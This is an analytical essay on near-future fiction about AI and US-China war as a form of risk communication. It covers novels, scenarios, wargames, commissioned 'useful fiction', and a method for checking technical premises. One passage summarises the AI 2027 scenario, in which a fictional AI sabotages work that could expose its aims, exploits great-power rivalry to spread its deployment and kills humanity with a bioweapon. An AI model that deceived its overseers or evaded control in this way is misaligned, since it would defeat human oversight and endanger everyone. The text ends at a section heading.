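# Near-future fiction about AI and great-power war as a way of communicating risk

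## What this fiction is and where it came from

Near-future fiction is set roughly one to sixty years ahead, in a world that has recognisably developed from the present. Since the 1870s, soldiers, journalists and, more recently, AI researchers have used such stories to warn the public and governments about a coming war or a dangerous technology. Recent stories are mostly about war between the United States and China, cyberattacks, and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Many are novels or films, and others are online narratives with dated events, charts and footnotes.

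The most serious of these stories deal with catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that would kill a large share of humanity or wreck its institutions. Several also deal with transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

A techno-thriller is a suspense story whose plot turns on real or plausible technology, usually military, described in detail. Useful fiction, also called FICINT (short for "fictional intelligence"), reads similarly, but its writers base it on cited research and intend it to inform planners or policy-makers. Its chief promoters are August Cole and P.W. Singer, who also run a company that sells it. Their paper *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction* gives the example of the US Cybersecurity Solarium Commission, whose members feared that nobody would read their 182-page report. They opened it with a short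 story about a congressional staffer drafting a law after cyberattacks on Washington.

A scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future. Its authors present it as an argument to be examined, often with little characterisation. In a wargame, people play decision-makers in an invented crisis so that researchers can study their choices. The designers write only the beginning of the crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared human experts with language models, gave players a briefing on a 2026 crisis in the Taiwan Strait, with large Chinese exercises and an American carrier group on its way from Japan. The players had to decide how to respond.

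These labels overlap, since "scenario" refers to a work's form and "useful fiction" to its purpose. Cole and Singer reasonably count one of the scenarios described below as useful fiction.

### One crisis in three forms

China moves on Taiwan, and Washington has to decide what to do. That crisis exists as a novel, a scenario and a wargame.

*2034* (2021), a novel by the former Marine Elliot Ackerman and the retired admiral James Stavridis, builds its crisis through its characters. According to a review in the Asian Review of Books, the American president is a woman elected as an independent, and the novel implies that she has to look tough. She authorises tactical nuclear weapons as China closes in on Taiwan. Readers who find her believable will probably find the escalation plausible too.

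The scenario, *The War That Never Was?*, has almost no characters. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, and Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, wrote it in 2020 for the U.S. Naval Institute and organized it like a staff paper, with sections on why now, how, and the response. Beijing delivers an ultimatum to Taipei on the evening of 18 January 2021, two days before a disputed American inauguration. Special forces out of uniform seize key facilities on the island, cyberattacks knock out parts of the power grid, and submarines close the strait. The president's advisers argue for two hours and postpone a decision until after the inauguration. By mid-morning on the 20th, Taiwan time, the island's president has capitulated, because American forces need more time than she has. Winnefeld and Morell give a reason for each step, so a sceptic who doubts one, such as Taiwan giving up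 in a day and a half, can check whether the rest of the scenario still holds.

A wargame's ending depends on its players' decisions. *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* reports on 15 runs of a Chinese invasion, which Cancian and Heginbotham organised with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian, 2025) explains that the game was set in 2028, that the players came from the American national security community and changed with every run, and that members of the intelligence agencies played China. The dangerous moment came in weeks three to five, when a China team that had got ashore was running out of ships and supplies. It then had to choose between accepting a bad settlement, facing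 likely defeat and using nuclear weapons, and seven China teams used nuclear weapons.

| | Novel: *2034* | Scenario: *The War That Never Was?* | Wargame: CSIS-MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the moves | Two authors, through invented characters | Two former officials, who give their reasons | Teams of players who do not know the ending |
| How it starts | A decoy trawler in the South China Sea | An ultimatum to Taipei | A Chinese landing on Taiwan |
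| Nuclear use | The US strikes first; both sides lose cities | None | From none at all to a global exchange |
| Outcomes | One: Shanghai destroyed, India brokers peace | One: Taiwan surrenders before US forces can act | Fifteen, three of them a nuclear holocaust |

In Ackerman and Stavridis's novel, the United States uses nuclear weapons first. An American team did so in only one of the 15 games, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The clearest risk of first use came from a Chinese side that thought it was losing. These results don't refute the novel, because the players acted as military commanders, the designers kept politics to a minimum, and Cancian warns that how often nuclear weapons were used in the games doesn't show how likely their use would be in a real war. But someone who reads only the novel sees one path to nuclear war and can't tell whether it is the most likely one.

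Wargame designers, like authors of fiction, shape the outcome, in their case through the rules they write. Cancian and Heginbotham's *The First Battle of the Next War* reports on 24 runs of a game that left out nuclear weapons. The United States, Taiwan and Japan usually defeated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but lost dozens of ships and tens of thousands of servicemembers. When the designers let players use nuclear weapons in a later version, total victory was no longer attainable.

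### From Dorking to AI 2027

George Chesney, an officer in Britain's Royal Engineers, turned to fiction after his letters about the poor state of the army had no effect. *The Battle of Dorking* appeared in 1871, just after Prussia had beaten France, and described a German-speaking enemy invading England. It quickly sold more than 80,000 copies and started a national argument about defence. Mick Ryan, who tells this history in Engelsberg Ideas' *Fiction for a future war*, counts over 400 works of military fiction between Chesney's story and 1914. The most successful may have been William Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910* (1906), which sold over a million copies and was translated into 27 languages. These writers were warning the British public, and through it the politicians who paid for the army and navy, of a new danger: a modern continental army on English soil.

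By the late 1970s the enemy in these stories was the Soviet Union. In *The Third World War: August 1985*, first published in Britain in 1978, the retired British general Sir John Hackett imagined a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. He was warning NATO governments and voters that their conventional forces were too weak to stop a Soviet attack.

Film-makers then turned to nuclear war itself. In 1983, *The Day After* showed American television viewers what an exchange of missiles would do to the people of Kansas and Missouri. In the cinema film *WarGames*, released the same year, a teenage hacker nearly starts a war through a military computer that cannot distinguish a game from an attack. Both films were made for the public, who would be the victims of such a war. President Reagan watched both films, and researchers surveyed viewers of *The Day After*.

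Tom Clancy's *The Hunt for Red October* followed in October 1984, published by the US Naval Institute's small press. Clancy made the techno-thriller a mass-market form. The danger in the novel is a technical surprise, a Soviet submarine so quiet that it could approach without warning and upset the nuclear balance. It is less clear whether Clancy was warning anyone. Dan Quayle, later vice president, said people read the novels "as the real thing", but they were reassuring. In Carnegie Council's *2054, with Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis* (2024), Stavridis objects to the comparison with Clancy because Clancy's good guys normally win in the last 15 minutes. He names Hackett, *On the Beach*, *Dr. Strangelove* and Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* as models for his own novels, and thinks these works were meant to frighten people out of a war.

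When Singer and Cole began *Ghost Fleet* in 2013, Washington's defence debate was about terrorism and insurgency. They wanted to bring the possibility of great-power war back into that debate, and to show a new weakness in American military superiority, which was that the satellites, networks and imported microchips behind it could be used to defeat it. They wrote mainly for officers, officials and contractors, and included endnotes so that those readers could check the technology. Singer told Weinberger, in an interview for The Intercept, that the notes also protected him and Cole from accusations of leaking secrets.

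*2034* returned to nuclear escalation and aimed at a wider public. Stavridis got the idea from *The Bedford Incident*, a 1963 novel about a naval confrontation that threatens to become a world war. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How an admiral and a war vet-turned-novelist teamed up* (2021), his editor told him he was not a novelist and introduced him to Ackerman, a novelist. WIRED devoted its entire February 2021 issue to the book. Ackerman and Stavridis wanted to frighten Americans who took their country's naval and technical lead for granted.

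The latest danger in this fiction is the AI itself. *2054* (2024), by Ackerman and Stavridis, treats AI as a prize that states compete for. In *AI 2027*, a web scenario published in April 2025 by a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the competition produces an AI that nobody controls. The group wrote for the public and for the few people in AI companies and governments who would have to make the decisions. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox say in an Effective Altruism Forum post that millions read it, including Vice President Vance. By their account, the 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, sets out what the same team thinks should happen, which is that the United States and China agree on a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040.

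The military branch of this fiction has also continued. In February 2026, the trade publication Defense One launched a series of stories by Singer and Cole called "Fictional Intelligence" (Defense One, 2026).

### Three works

*Ghost Fleet: A Novel of the Next World War* (2015), by P.W. Singer and August Cole, begins after a group of officers and business oligarchs called the Directorate has replaced China's Communist Party. According to the Washington Free Beacon's reviewer, the Directorate launches a surprise attack on the United States in a dispute over undersea gas, with Russia as its ally. The attack starts in space and cyberspace. Stratford's review of *Ghost Fleet* (2016), in a CIA journal, describes malware in microchips that disables American weapons and communications, the occupation of Hawaii, and a Chinese method of destroying missile submarines at sea. Survivors on Oahu fight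 as insurgents. The navy brings old ships out of storage, and Captain Jamie Simmons commands the USS *Zumwalt*, which carries an experimental weapon. Silicon Valley firms, a billionaire and the hackers of Anonymous help turn the war in America's favor. The book has nearly 400 endnotes.

In *2034: A Novel of the Next World War* (2021), an American patrol under Sarah Hunt is lured into a trap when it goes to help a Chinese trawler in the South China Sea and finds advanced communications equipment aboard. Iran, China's ally, captures an F-35 and its pilot, and China offers an exchange. American University's *Book Review of 2034* traces the war from the failure of those talks. Chinese cyberattacks cut American communications, the United States loses 37 warships, and Chinese forces close in on Taiwan. Russia cuts undersea internet cables. The United States destroys the port of Zhanjiang with a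 nuclear weapon, and China destroys San Diego and Galveston. Washington sends aircraft against three more Chinese cities. India shoots down most of them, but one pilot reaches Shanghai and kills more than 30 million people. A peace agreement made in New Delhi leaves India the leading power.

In *2054*, an assassin uses a new technology to kill, American politics breaks down, and several states race to merge human and machine intelligence. *2084* is about a climate war in which Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil attack the United States using a plan drawn up by an AI called Beginner's Mind. Penguin Press gave its publication date as 12 May 2026. Its subtitle is *A Novel of Future War*, as given in Publishers Weekly's review, *2084* (2026). Zacks's review, *War, Climate, and AI Collide in "2084"*, has *A Novel of the Climate War* in its heading but the usual subtitle at the end.

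*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI agents take over its research. China, short of chips, steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027. By autumn, OpenBrain's researchers suspect that their newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging work that could expose its aims. China is only two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to continue. In the race ending, they do. The AI uses the rivalry with China as an excuse to be deployed more and more widely, and once it has enough robots, it kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, according to the AI 2027 summary, outside researchers join OpenBrain, which returns to a design whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence obeys the committee, which mostly governs well, and the Americans make a deal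 with China's weaker, misaligned AI, giving it resources in deep space.

### The claim

Writers of this fiction disagree about whether they are predicting anything. Stavridis calls his novels cautionary rather than predictive, and Singer says much the same of fictional intelligence. Kokotajlo and his colleagues write that their goal is "predictive accuracy". They also say that 2027 was their single most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. All of them hope that readers who experience the disaster in fiction will help prevent it. That hope depends on three claims, each of which could be wrong even if the other two are right.

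A cautionary story has to describe the danger correctly. The technology must be able to do roughly what it does in the plot, and governments must be able to blunder into war in roughly the way the plot describes. The date, and even the outcome, can be wrong. Le Queux correctly predicted that Britain would fight Germany, but the German landing on the east coast, which his readers would have prepared for, never happened.

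To work as risk communication, this fiction has to change readers' minds. Sales and page views measure how many people it reached, but those people may have already believed its warning or forgotten it within a month. Showing a change requires asking readers what they think before and after reading, or comparing them with people who read something else.

The fiction also has to change decisions. Cole and Singer say they have briefed more than 75 military and government organisations on *Ghost Fleet*, and that none of their other work had as much effect on policy. Invitations to give briefings show that officials were interested, but the officials may have already decided what to do and found the novel a good way to explain their decision to everyone else.

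## Choosing the audience, the purpose and the form

Anyone commissioning a story to change a decision has to settle who makes that decision before anyone writes a plot. The best main character often depends on who the reader is. In *Useful Fiction*, Singer told Anderson (2022) about a story for a company whose leaders needed to understand the risks of moving their data to the cloud. His team put a chief executive in row 27 of a commercial flight, on the way to explain a failed migration to Congress. In other stories the main character was a young soldier or a customer entering a shop.

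A published story also reaches people it wasn't written for. In *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, Singer and Cole (2025) recall that a Chinese officer who reviewed their novel for a military college concluded that they wanted to justify an American build-up and start a war with China. They had meant to show Americans how badly such a war might go. Anyone who commissions a story about war with China should assume that Chinese officers will read it.

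### Four purposes

A story can make the public aware of a danger, help planners find weaknesses, promote a particular policy, or let readers rehearse a decision. Trying to do all four at once is risky because an ending that serves one purpose can ruin another.

In a story meant to raise public awareness, the disaster usually has to happen, because a last-minute rescue would leave readers relieved. Stavridis had that complaint about Clancy. He told Publishers Weekly that he chose novels because they reach a broader audience and let him imagine very dark scenarios. The story succeeds if people who weren't worried before reading it become worried for the right reason and still are a month later.

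Fiction for planners who are looking for weaknesses succeeds if it shows them one that wasn't already on their list. It needs a competent enemy and equipment that breaks, and the ending matters less than the moment when the plan fails. Around 2005 the Canadian army hired the novelist Karl Schroeder to turn a long study of future threats into a novella, *Crisis in Zefra*, in which peacekeepers with drones and advanced body armour get caught in a street battle. According to Liptak's *How the US military uses sci-fi to imagine the future of war*, Schroeder anticipated some of the trouble that mobile phones would cause on a battlefield. France's Red Team, a group of novelists and screenwriters working for the armed forces ministry, has tried stranger premises. In one of its stories, described in The Story's *Want to predict the wars of tomorrow?*, the army must evacuate towns during an epidemic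 while people have become so dogmatic that a vegan cannot see a butcher's shop. A planner might find this useful because evacuation plans assume that people agree on what is happening, although the magazine's writer couldn't see what it had to do with preparing for war.

An author who wants to promote a policy needs a plot in which the policy, or the lack of it, causes the outcome. The Solarium commission's story showed Washington after the attacks that the commission's recommendations were supposed to prevent. Singer and Cole's company did the opposite for the Australian military, which had a 21-page paper on reforming its education system. In the company's story, "An Eye for a Storm", an officer on a future embassy evacuation does well because the reforms have worked. Neither story can test its policy, because the author assumed from the start that the policy works. Such a story succeeds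 if it leads the people in charge to adopt a policy they otherwise wouldn't have.

A story meant to help readers rehearse a decision should either stop before the decision or show several attempts at it. In Ernest Swinton's *The Defence of Duffer's Drift* (1904), the classic example, a lieutenant with orders to hold a river crossing in the Boer War dreams the battle six times and learns from his mistakes each time. The modern equivalent is the "pre-read", a short story that players receive before a wargame. Stories of this kind succeed if readers make better decisions in situations the stories didn't cover.

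Endings can also work against an author's stated purpose. Singer and Cole wanted readers of *Burn-In*, their 2020 novel about an FBI agent and the robot she trains, to prepare for the dangers of automation as well as its benefits. But Voyles, reviewing the novel in *"Useful Fiction" Could Help Us Shape the Future*, finds that the plot mostly shows off how well a person and a machine can work together.

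Prevention is the hardest result to measure. *The French army's Red Team program* describes the French stories as a way to make officers act against imaginary dangers before they become real. But if no war happens, a commissioner can't tell whether the stories helped prevent it, and so needs a result that is easier to observe, such as a changed plan or a different vote.

### How Singer and Cole build a story

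Singer and Cole start with a research question. In Gizmodo's *How Ghost Fleet Nails The Perfect Vision of World War III*, Singer said that for *Ghost Fleet* they asked what the risks of a world war were in this century, how it would differ from earlier wars, and whether they could write a gripping book about it. They also treat the story as essential. Someone once approached them about writing a book like *Ghost Fleet* on American health policy, but by their account the idea went no further because that person had no characters and no story.

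Singer and Cole then apply what they call the rule of the real. Every technology must already exist or be in development, and the places must be real. A fictional hacker has to use a method that someone has already used or demonstrated, for instance at a hacker convention. The rule excludes magic, but "in development" is a broad category. In one scene of *Ghost Fleet*, a doctor wires up a prisoner's brain and starts to interfere with his memory and will. The real implant behind the scene, BrainGate, lets paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic hand. An endnote can show that the implant exists without showing that an interrogator could use it this way. Some prototypes also never become weapons. The US Navy dropped its railgun, which features in the novel, though Singer and Cole think it did so too early.

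The timeline has to be realistic too. Cole and Singer advise going no more than a generation or two ahead, because after that nobody can say much about technology or politics. Even within that limit, they expect old equipment and bureaucracy to survive. The FBI agent in *Burn-In* has glasses that draw on face-recognition cameras everywhere, but her network connects badly with the Washington police's older equipment. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which once hired Singer and Cole, has since gone well past their limit. Its collection *Creative Futures*, which Coventry University (2026) announced in February, includes stories set as far ahead as 2122. Stories set that far ahead may lead planners to question their assumptions, but nobody can check them against a prototype.

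The research resembles a journalist's. In *Traveling Back to Look Ahead at the Future of War*, Cole and Singer list as sources Pentagon research contracts, wargames they organised themselves, and meetings with destroyer captains, fighter pilots, Chinese generals and anonymous hackers. In interviews, fighter pilots explained what moves they would make in a future dogfight and how conflicted they felt about sharing the sky with drones.

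The story comes with source notes, as *Ghost Fleet* did. The notes back up the technology in the story, credit other people's work and point readers to further work. Cole and Singer think they can also make the story more gripping.

Expert readers then review a draft. For *Ghost Fleet*, these included four-star admirals, one of the inventors of the internet and a writer from *Game of Thrones*, who covered the military, the technology and the entertainment. The list is good, but none of the named readers had the job of questioning whether the war would start or whether it would stay non-nuclear.

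The last step is to brief the people who could act on the story. Before the novel came out in June 2015, Singer had spoken to 600 naval officers and to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. These talks probably helped the book a great deal, but they also make the book's own effect hard to isolate, because many of its most important readers also heard the argument from Singer.

### Who pays, and what the client can rule out

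Singer told Anderson that after *Ghost Fleet*, governments and businesses asked for the same thing "on our topic", rather than one the authors chose. By autumn 2022 the company had signed its 39th contract, and its clients included NATO, the British, Canadian and Australian governments and some Fortune 500 firms. Three years later Singer and Cole counted more than 60 partners.

American federal records give some idea of what this fiction costs. *Useful Fiction LLC*, a page in Sweetspot's directory of government contractors, lists ten awards to the company worth $1,711,005 in total, including $1,156,410 from the Army, $388,693 from the Navy and $121,632 from Special Operations Command. The average award, about $171,000, is small for a defence department but large for short stories. Dstl offered less. Its tender, recorded by Contracts Finder (2020), was for between £10,000 and £113,000 and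 covered illustrated stories on eight subjects, from quantum technology to cyberpsychology, so it offered at most about £14,000 a subject.

The US Army planned to hire Useful Fiction without competitive bidding to write stories for its operations manual, according to *Intent to Sole Source Fictional Intelligence Field Manual Stories* (2023). Marine special operations forces announced a similar plan in 2025, according to SamSearch's *Fictional Intelligence Support* (2025).

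A client can limit a story through the terms of the commission, without censoring anything. In March 2025 a Navy research centre in San Diego paid the company $249,900 for stories and art. According to SAM Daily's *Award Synopsis Notice* (2025), they were to describe how the Navy will use technology the centre develops. A writer could still show the technology failing, but would have to deliver that story to the people who built it.

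*Task Force Talon*, a novel that Singer and Cole wrote for the Army, raises the same doubt. Its hero, Major Derek Washington, has to learn to lead under fire in a war of drones, cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation. Because the book teaches the lessons of the Army's operations manual, its story is unlikely to show that the manual is wrong. Army Times' *Army taps Ghost Fleet authors to write novel on multi-domain warfare* (2024), written by a journalist who discloses that she has worked for the company, reports that Singer advises organisations managing change to tell their people that they are heroes of the change and not its victims. That may well motivate soldiers, but it is a poor way to find out what is wrong with the plan.

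The Joint Special Operations University's press published *Operation LOCK-IN* (2026), by Cole and Singer, with a note that the press had not modified it and that the views were the authors' own. The book depicts special operations teams achieving a strategic effect with technology they will soon have, so an editor at that university would have had little reason to object.

Clients sometimes pay for stories in which things go badly for their own side. One of the stories that Singer and Cole wrote for Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, includes a swarm of drones that kills hundreds of people in London. Another, according to Forces News, suggests that a country with better quantum computers could invade Britain. The Crown owns the copyright, and the ministry's page for Singer and Cole's *Stories from the Future* (2021) carries a disclaimer that the stories are neither predictions nor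 official views, even where a character from a real organisation voices them.

It's hard to know how typical this is, because outsiders see only what clients release. Singer says that some of his company's work has been for the client alone, and Université PSL, which coordinates the Red Team, describes part of the French work as strictly confidential, so the harshest stories may be the ones kept secret. Secrecy also limits retired officials who write without a commission. Stavridis still has a security clearance, and he told Publishers Weekly that avoiding classified material was the hardest part of writing his novels.

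### Comparing the forms

A commercial novel keeps readers' attention for hours and costs the commissioner nothing if a publisher pays, but it is slow to produce. Singer and Cole took two or three years over *Ghost Fleet*, and events can overtake a book before or after it appears. *2034*, for example, mentions a one-term Pence presidency. Stavridis thinks readers forgive such details if the larger themes remain plausible. He is probably right about readers who came for the story, but planners may be less forgiving.

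A sequel lets a novelist revise an earlier scenario. Ryan, a retired Australian general, described a failed Chinese invasion of Taiwan in *White Sun War* (2023). In *Pacific Storm*, due from Naval Institute Press on 16 March 2027, a new leader in Beijing has learned from that failure and attacks across the Pacific instead, from the Aleutians to Guam and Papua New Guinea. Ryan has also drawn on the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. He hopes the book will make military institutions rethink their strategy, leadership and technology, so its most important readers will be a small share of the people who buy it.

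Short stories and graphic novels suit a commissioner who knows who should read them. *Invisible Force*, a 71-page graphic novel from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point and Arizona State University, is set in 2030. A drought leads to a refugee crisis and then a war between two African countries, and American and French troops guard the borders for the UN. A disinformation campaign shows the Americans destroying religious sites and giving refugees tainted vaccines, and an information-warfare specialist has to respond as support at home falls. Cole and Singer argue that comics suit this subject because information warfare also combines words and pictures. A comic can also show soldiers the fake video that the local population sees, whereas a lecture would have to describe it.

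A small audience can still be worth having. The readership figures for "An Eye for a Storm" all come from its seller, Useful Fiction. Singer told Anderson that the story had 15,000 readers by 2022, and the company's *Visualizing Strategies, Research, and Reports* puts its readership at more than a hundred times that of the original paper. If both claims are right, the paper had about 150 readers at most, which is a low baseline. The company also names Australia's defence chief and at least seven American four-star officers among the story's readers.

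Annie Jacobsen, an American journalist, writes non-fiction scenarios in the style of a thriller. *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024) goes from a North Korean missile launch to global nuclear war in little more than an hour. According to Semafor's *A 'page-turning thriller' of biological terror* (2026), she based it on dozens of interviews. Her sequel, *Biological War*, imagines terrorists using an engineered bacterium that releases a second pathogen when doctors treat it, an idea taken from a real Soviet programme. A former British government adviser called the book a better briefing than the one Downing Street received. The form's great advantage is that the author can stop the action to explain how a warning system works, whereas a novelist has to find a character who would plausibly say it. The non-fiction label may also make readers forget that the events are invented.

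A free web scenario can reach as many people as a bestseller, as *AI 2027* did. The writers can link each claim to a source and correct a mistake the same day, though readers who have already left won't see the correction. A policy-maker can read the summary in a few minutes and check the appendix for any assumption that seems doubtful. But someone has to pay for the writers' time, and a site without a well-known author or a publisher's publicity may get no readers.

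Film reaches the most people but explains the least. By the usual estimate, about 100 million Americans watched the first broadcast of *The Day After*, and no commissioned story has had an audience near that size. A film also has no endnotes, costs millions, and is almost impossible to correct once people have seen it. Commercial pressures may also determine who the enemy is. Singer mocks the remake of *Red Dawn* for having North Korea invade the United States. As of 2025, he and Cole still thought that American films and television mostly avoided great-power war, and they considered series made in Norway and Taiwan braver.

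| Form | Reach | Cost to the commissioner | Attention | Room for evidence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial novel | Wide if it sells | Low, but takes years | Many hours | Endnotes | New edition or sequel |
| Commissioned story or graphic novel | Small, chosen | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Under an hour or two | Notes, or the report it accompanies | Easy to reissue |
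| Narrated non-fiction scenario | Wide if it sells | Low if a publisher pays | Many hours | Explanation in the text, plus notes | New edition |
| Free web scenario | From almost nobody to millions | The authors' time | Minutes to hours | Links, charts, appendices | Same day |
| Film | Up to 100 million | Millions of dollars | About two hours | Almost none | Almost impossible |

A short commissioned story is usually the best choice when the audience is planners or the purpose is to rehearse a decision, since reach hardly matters in those cases. A public awareness campaign needs a novel, a narrated scenario or a film, and its organizers have to accept that any mistakes in the work will stay in circulation. Reliable sales figures for the recent novels are scarce, and the label "bestseller" gives little indication of how many copies a book sold.

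### Why not write a report?

The authors' main reason for writing fiction rather than a report is that nobody would read the report. Schroeder's Canadian clients already had their scenarios in massive reports, which were no use to ordinary soldiers. Singer argues that a general spends the week dealing with the inbox, but may read a story on a plane or over weekend coffee and then recommend it. Cole adds that the further people get into a novel, the more they want to finish it, which isn't always true of a white paper.

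They also think a story makes a difficult idea easier to grasp. Singer's example, in an interview with Washingtonian, is algorithmic bias, where an AI system discriminates even though nobody programmed it to. Few people will read an academic paper on it, so *Burn-In* presents it through an FBI agent trying to pick out a terrorist in a crowded railway station. Tim Dafforn, chief scientific adviser at Britain's defence ministry, says in *Science fiction prepares military for complex and unpredictable future of technology* that fiction also lets planners explore how people will use a technology, including in cases that look unlikely today.

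These are good reasons to expect that people will read a story and care about it, but they don't show that readers will end up with more accurate beliefs. Singer acknowledged to Anderson that emotion drives the sale, "as every used-car salesman knows".

Critics object that a writer who needs to sell copies or please a client will choose whatever is exciting. *Ghost Fleet* partly supports this objection. Discover's *Ghost Fleet's Fiction Aims to Shape Minds on Future Wars* reports that the novel keeps readers hooked with a family drama, a Marine turned insurgent and a serial killer. The killer does little harm to the book's argument, but keeping the war non-nuclear is a more serious problem. When Gizmodo asked how plausible a non-nuclear war between the United States and China was, Singer joked that the nuclear version would make a shorter and much less interesting book. He then gave real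 reasons, such as both militaries planning for a conventional war. But a 400-page war novel needs a war that lasts, so an author who has promised one has a motive to believe that the war could stay non-nuclear.

A paying client usually pushes instead for competent staff and equipment that works. The Story finds the resulting prose shallow and notes that ambiguity is largely absent. I would worry more about the lack of ambiguity than the prose, because a leader in a crisis seldom knows what the other side is doing.

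Cole told the magazine that he wouldn't suggest basing a national security strategy on a novel. He recommends fiction for showing people what a strategy would look like if it succeeded, which is a narrower use than testing whether it will succeed.

### A worked brief

Suppose a European defence ministry wants a story about AI and great-power war, and writes in its first draft of the brief that the story should "raise awareness of escalation risks among decision-makers". That goal is too vague to guide a writer or to let anyone judge afterwards whether the story worked.

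A better brief specifies an audience of 200 officers on a staff course, some of whom will later plan cyber and space operations. It also specifies one belief to change. The ministry suspects that many of these officers assume an enemy will recognise a limited cyberattack on a military satellite as limited. It wants them to ask first whether the satellite also serves the enemy's nuclear forces, because if it does, the enemy might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear one.

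The purpose is to rehearse a decision, so the form is a 4,000-word story with two pages of source notes, followed by a seminar. A novel would take too long and a film would cost too much. In the story, an AI planning tool puts a satellite near the top of its target list because losing it would badly disrupt the enemy's communications. A tired major finds an old report suggesting that the satellite also carries missile warnings. The report may be out of date, and the story ends with her commander wanting an answer in eleven minutes.

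The fee is £14,000, about the most the British tender allowed per subject. Under the contract, the ministry may correct facts and remove secrets but not change the ending, and the author may publish the story. Three experts read the draft: a satellite operator, a specialist in the enemy's nuclear doctrine, and an officer who thinks the premise is wrong.

Before anyone starts writing, the ministry also agrees what would count as failure. Half the officers, chosen at random, will get the story, and the other half will get a two-page memo with the same facts. A month later, all 200 will plan strikes on ten targets, one of which also serves nuclear forces. Instructors who don't know who read what will count how many officers in each group object to striking that target. The story has failed if the share who object isn't at least 15 percentage points higher among its readers, however much they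 enjoyed it. The threshold is that high because a smaller gap between groups of 100 could easily be chance, and because the memo is much cheaper. The story has also failed if its readers object just as often to the other nine targets, because they will have learned to fear cyberattacks in general rather than to check what a satellite does.

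## Checking the technology: cyberattack and artificial intelligence

The ministry's satellite story depends on one technical fact, which a satellite operator can check in an afternoon. A novel about a world war may depend on a dozen, and authors rarely write them down. They can make a list by marking every event in the synopsis that happens only because a machine worked, then writing each one as a sentence that says who can do what, to which equipment, from how far away and for how long. "China has cyber superiority" is too vague for anyone to dispute, but a naval engineer can argue with "China can take over every computer on an American destroyer from several miles away, and keep control until the ship sinks".

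Each premise on the list then faces four questions:

- Does it exist, at least as a prototype or a demonstrated attack?
- What limits it, such as range, cost, time or access?
- What would the defender do, in the first hour and in the first month?
- Does the plot survive if it works only half the time?

Singer and Cole's rule of the real covers only whether a technology exists. Whether the plot still works if the technology works only half the time is the easiest question to answer, because it needs no expert. The writer rewrites the scene with a device that keeps failing and checks whether the next chapter can still happen.

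### China's cyber weapons in *2034*

Nelson's *Book Review*, in a US Air Force journal, describes the device at the centre of *2034*, a jamming system that gives China full control of computers within a certain radius. Chinese forces use it to shut down three American destroyers and then the fleet that comes after them. A device with a limited range might explain how China disables the ships, but it can't explain how China shuts down the White House's systems from the other side of the world. China's cyber advantage in the novel combines four separate premises, some much weaker than others.

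| Premise | What exists | What limits it | What the defender would do | If it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China takes over ships' computers | Jammers that drown out radios; malware for particular systems | A jammer can't give a computer orders, and each system needs its own way in | Isolate and restart systems, steer and fire by hand | Some ships fight back and the ambush is costly |
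| Hackers land an F-35 in Iran | Software that can briefly override the pilot to avoid the ground | No known link for flying the jet remotely | Switch systems off, or eject | The pilot ejects over Iran |
| All White House systems fail | Malware that wipes office networks | Military and nuclear communications run separately | Move to other sites, aircraft and networks | The president learns things late |
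| The US can't answer in kind | Nothing | The US has large cyber forces of its own | Retaliate | The president has an option short of nuclear weapons |

The F-35 landing itself matters surprisingly little to the plot, which only needs Iran to hold an American pilot. A pilot who ejected from a failing aircraft would serve as well. The plot depends most on the United States being unable to respond with a massive cyberattack. Kathryn Urban, in American University's review, quotes the novel's explanation for why it doesn't launch one: "The only problem was that they couldn't." If the Americans could, the president would have something to try before she used a nuclear weapon.

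Urban finds it far-fetched that Chinese hackers could slip so easily into American military networks and that the United States would be helpless against them. Woodson's *Book Review* is harsher. It calls the premise "cyber magic" and compares the American recovery to *Independence Day*, in which a can-do attitude defeats the aliens. It also argues that any administration since the 1960s would have treated the loss of communications with its nuclear forces as a first strike and answered with massive retaliation. That probably goes too far, since a president who saw no missiles coming would have good reason to wait. But somebody in the White House should ask within minutes whether the submarines can still receive orders.

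Part of Urban's case is out of date. In 2021 she thought China's real advantages lay in influence operations and the theft of intellectual property. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, and they believed it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. A novelist can now assume that Chinese hackers are already inside some American systems on the first day of a war. The claim that they could control a whole fleet is much bigger, and nothing since 2021 has made it more believable.

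The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who reviewed the novel for Persuasion, is kinder. He also doubts that China could dominate so completely by 2034, but he calls the idea "a useful admonition" because the main field of competition has shifted and could shift again. His more relevant point for a writer is that blinding the American commanders lets carriers operate near enemy shores and stay important to the story. Otherwise, long-range cruise and ballistic missiles would threaten the carriers, and the navy would probably have to withdraw them early, leaving the heroic naval aviators with much less to do. Fukuyama suspects that the book would have been very different if Stavridis had commanded submarines.

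So a half-working device leads to a different war, fought largely with missiles and submarines. It also means Ackerman and Stavridis didn't need the device to show that the American fleet was vulnerable, since existing missiles would have been enough. Nelson concludes from the book that the United States should keep some "dumb" bombs, navigation equipment and aircraft that nobody can hack. That advice is sound because it would be useful even against a much weaker attack than the one in the novel.

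### What an attack on a military network needs

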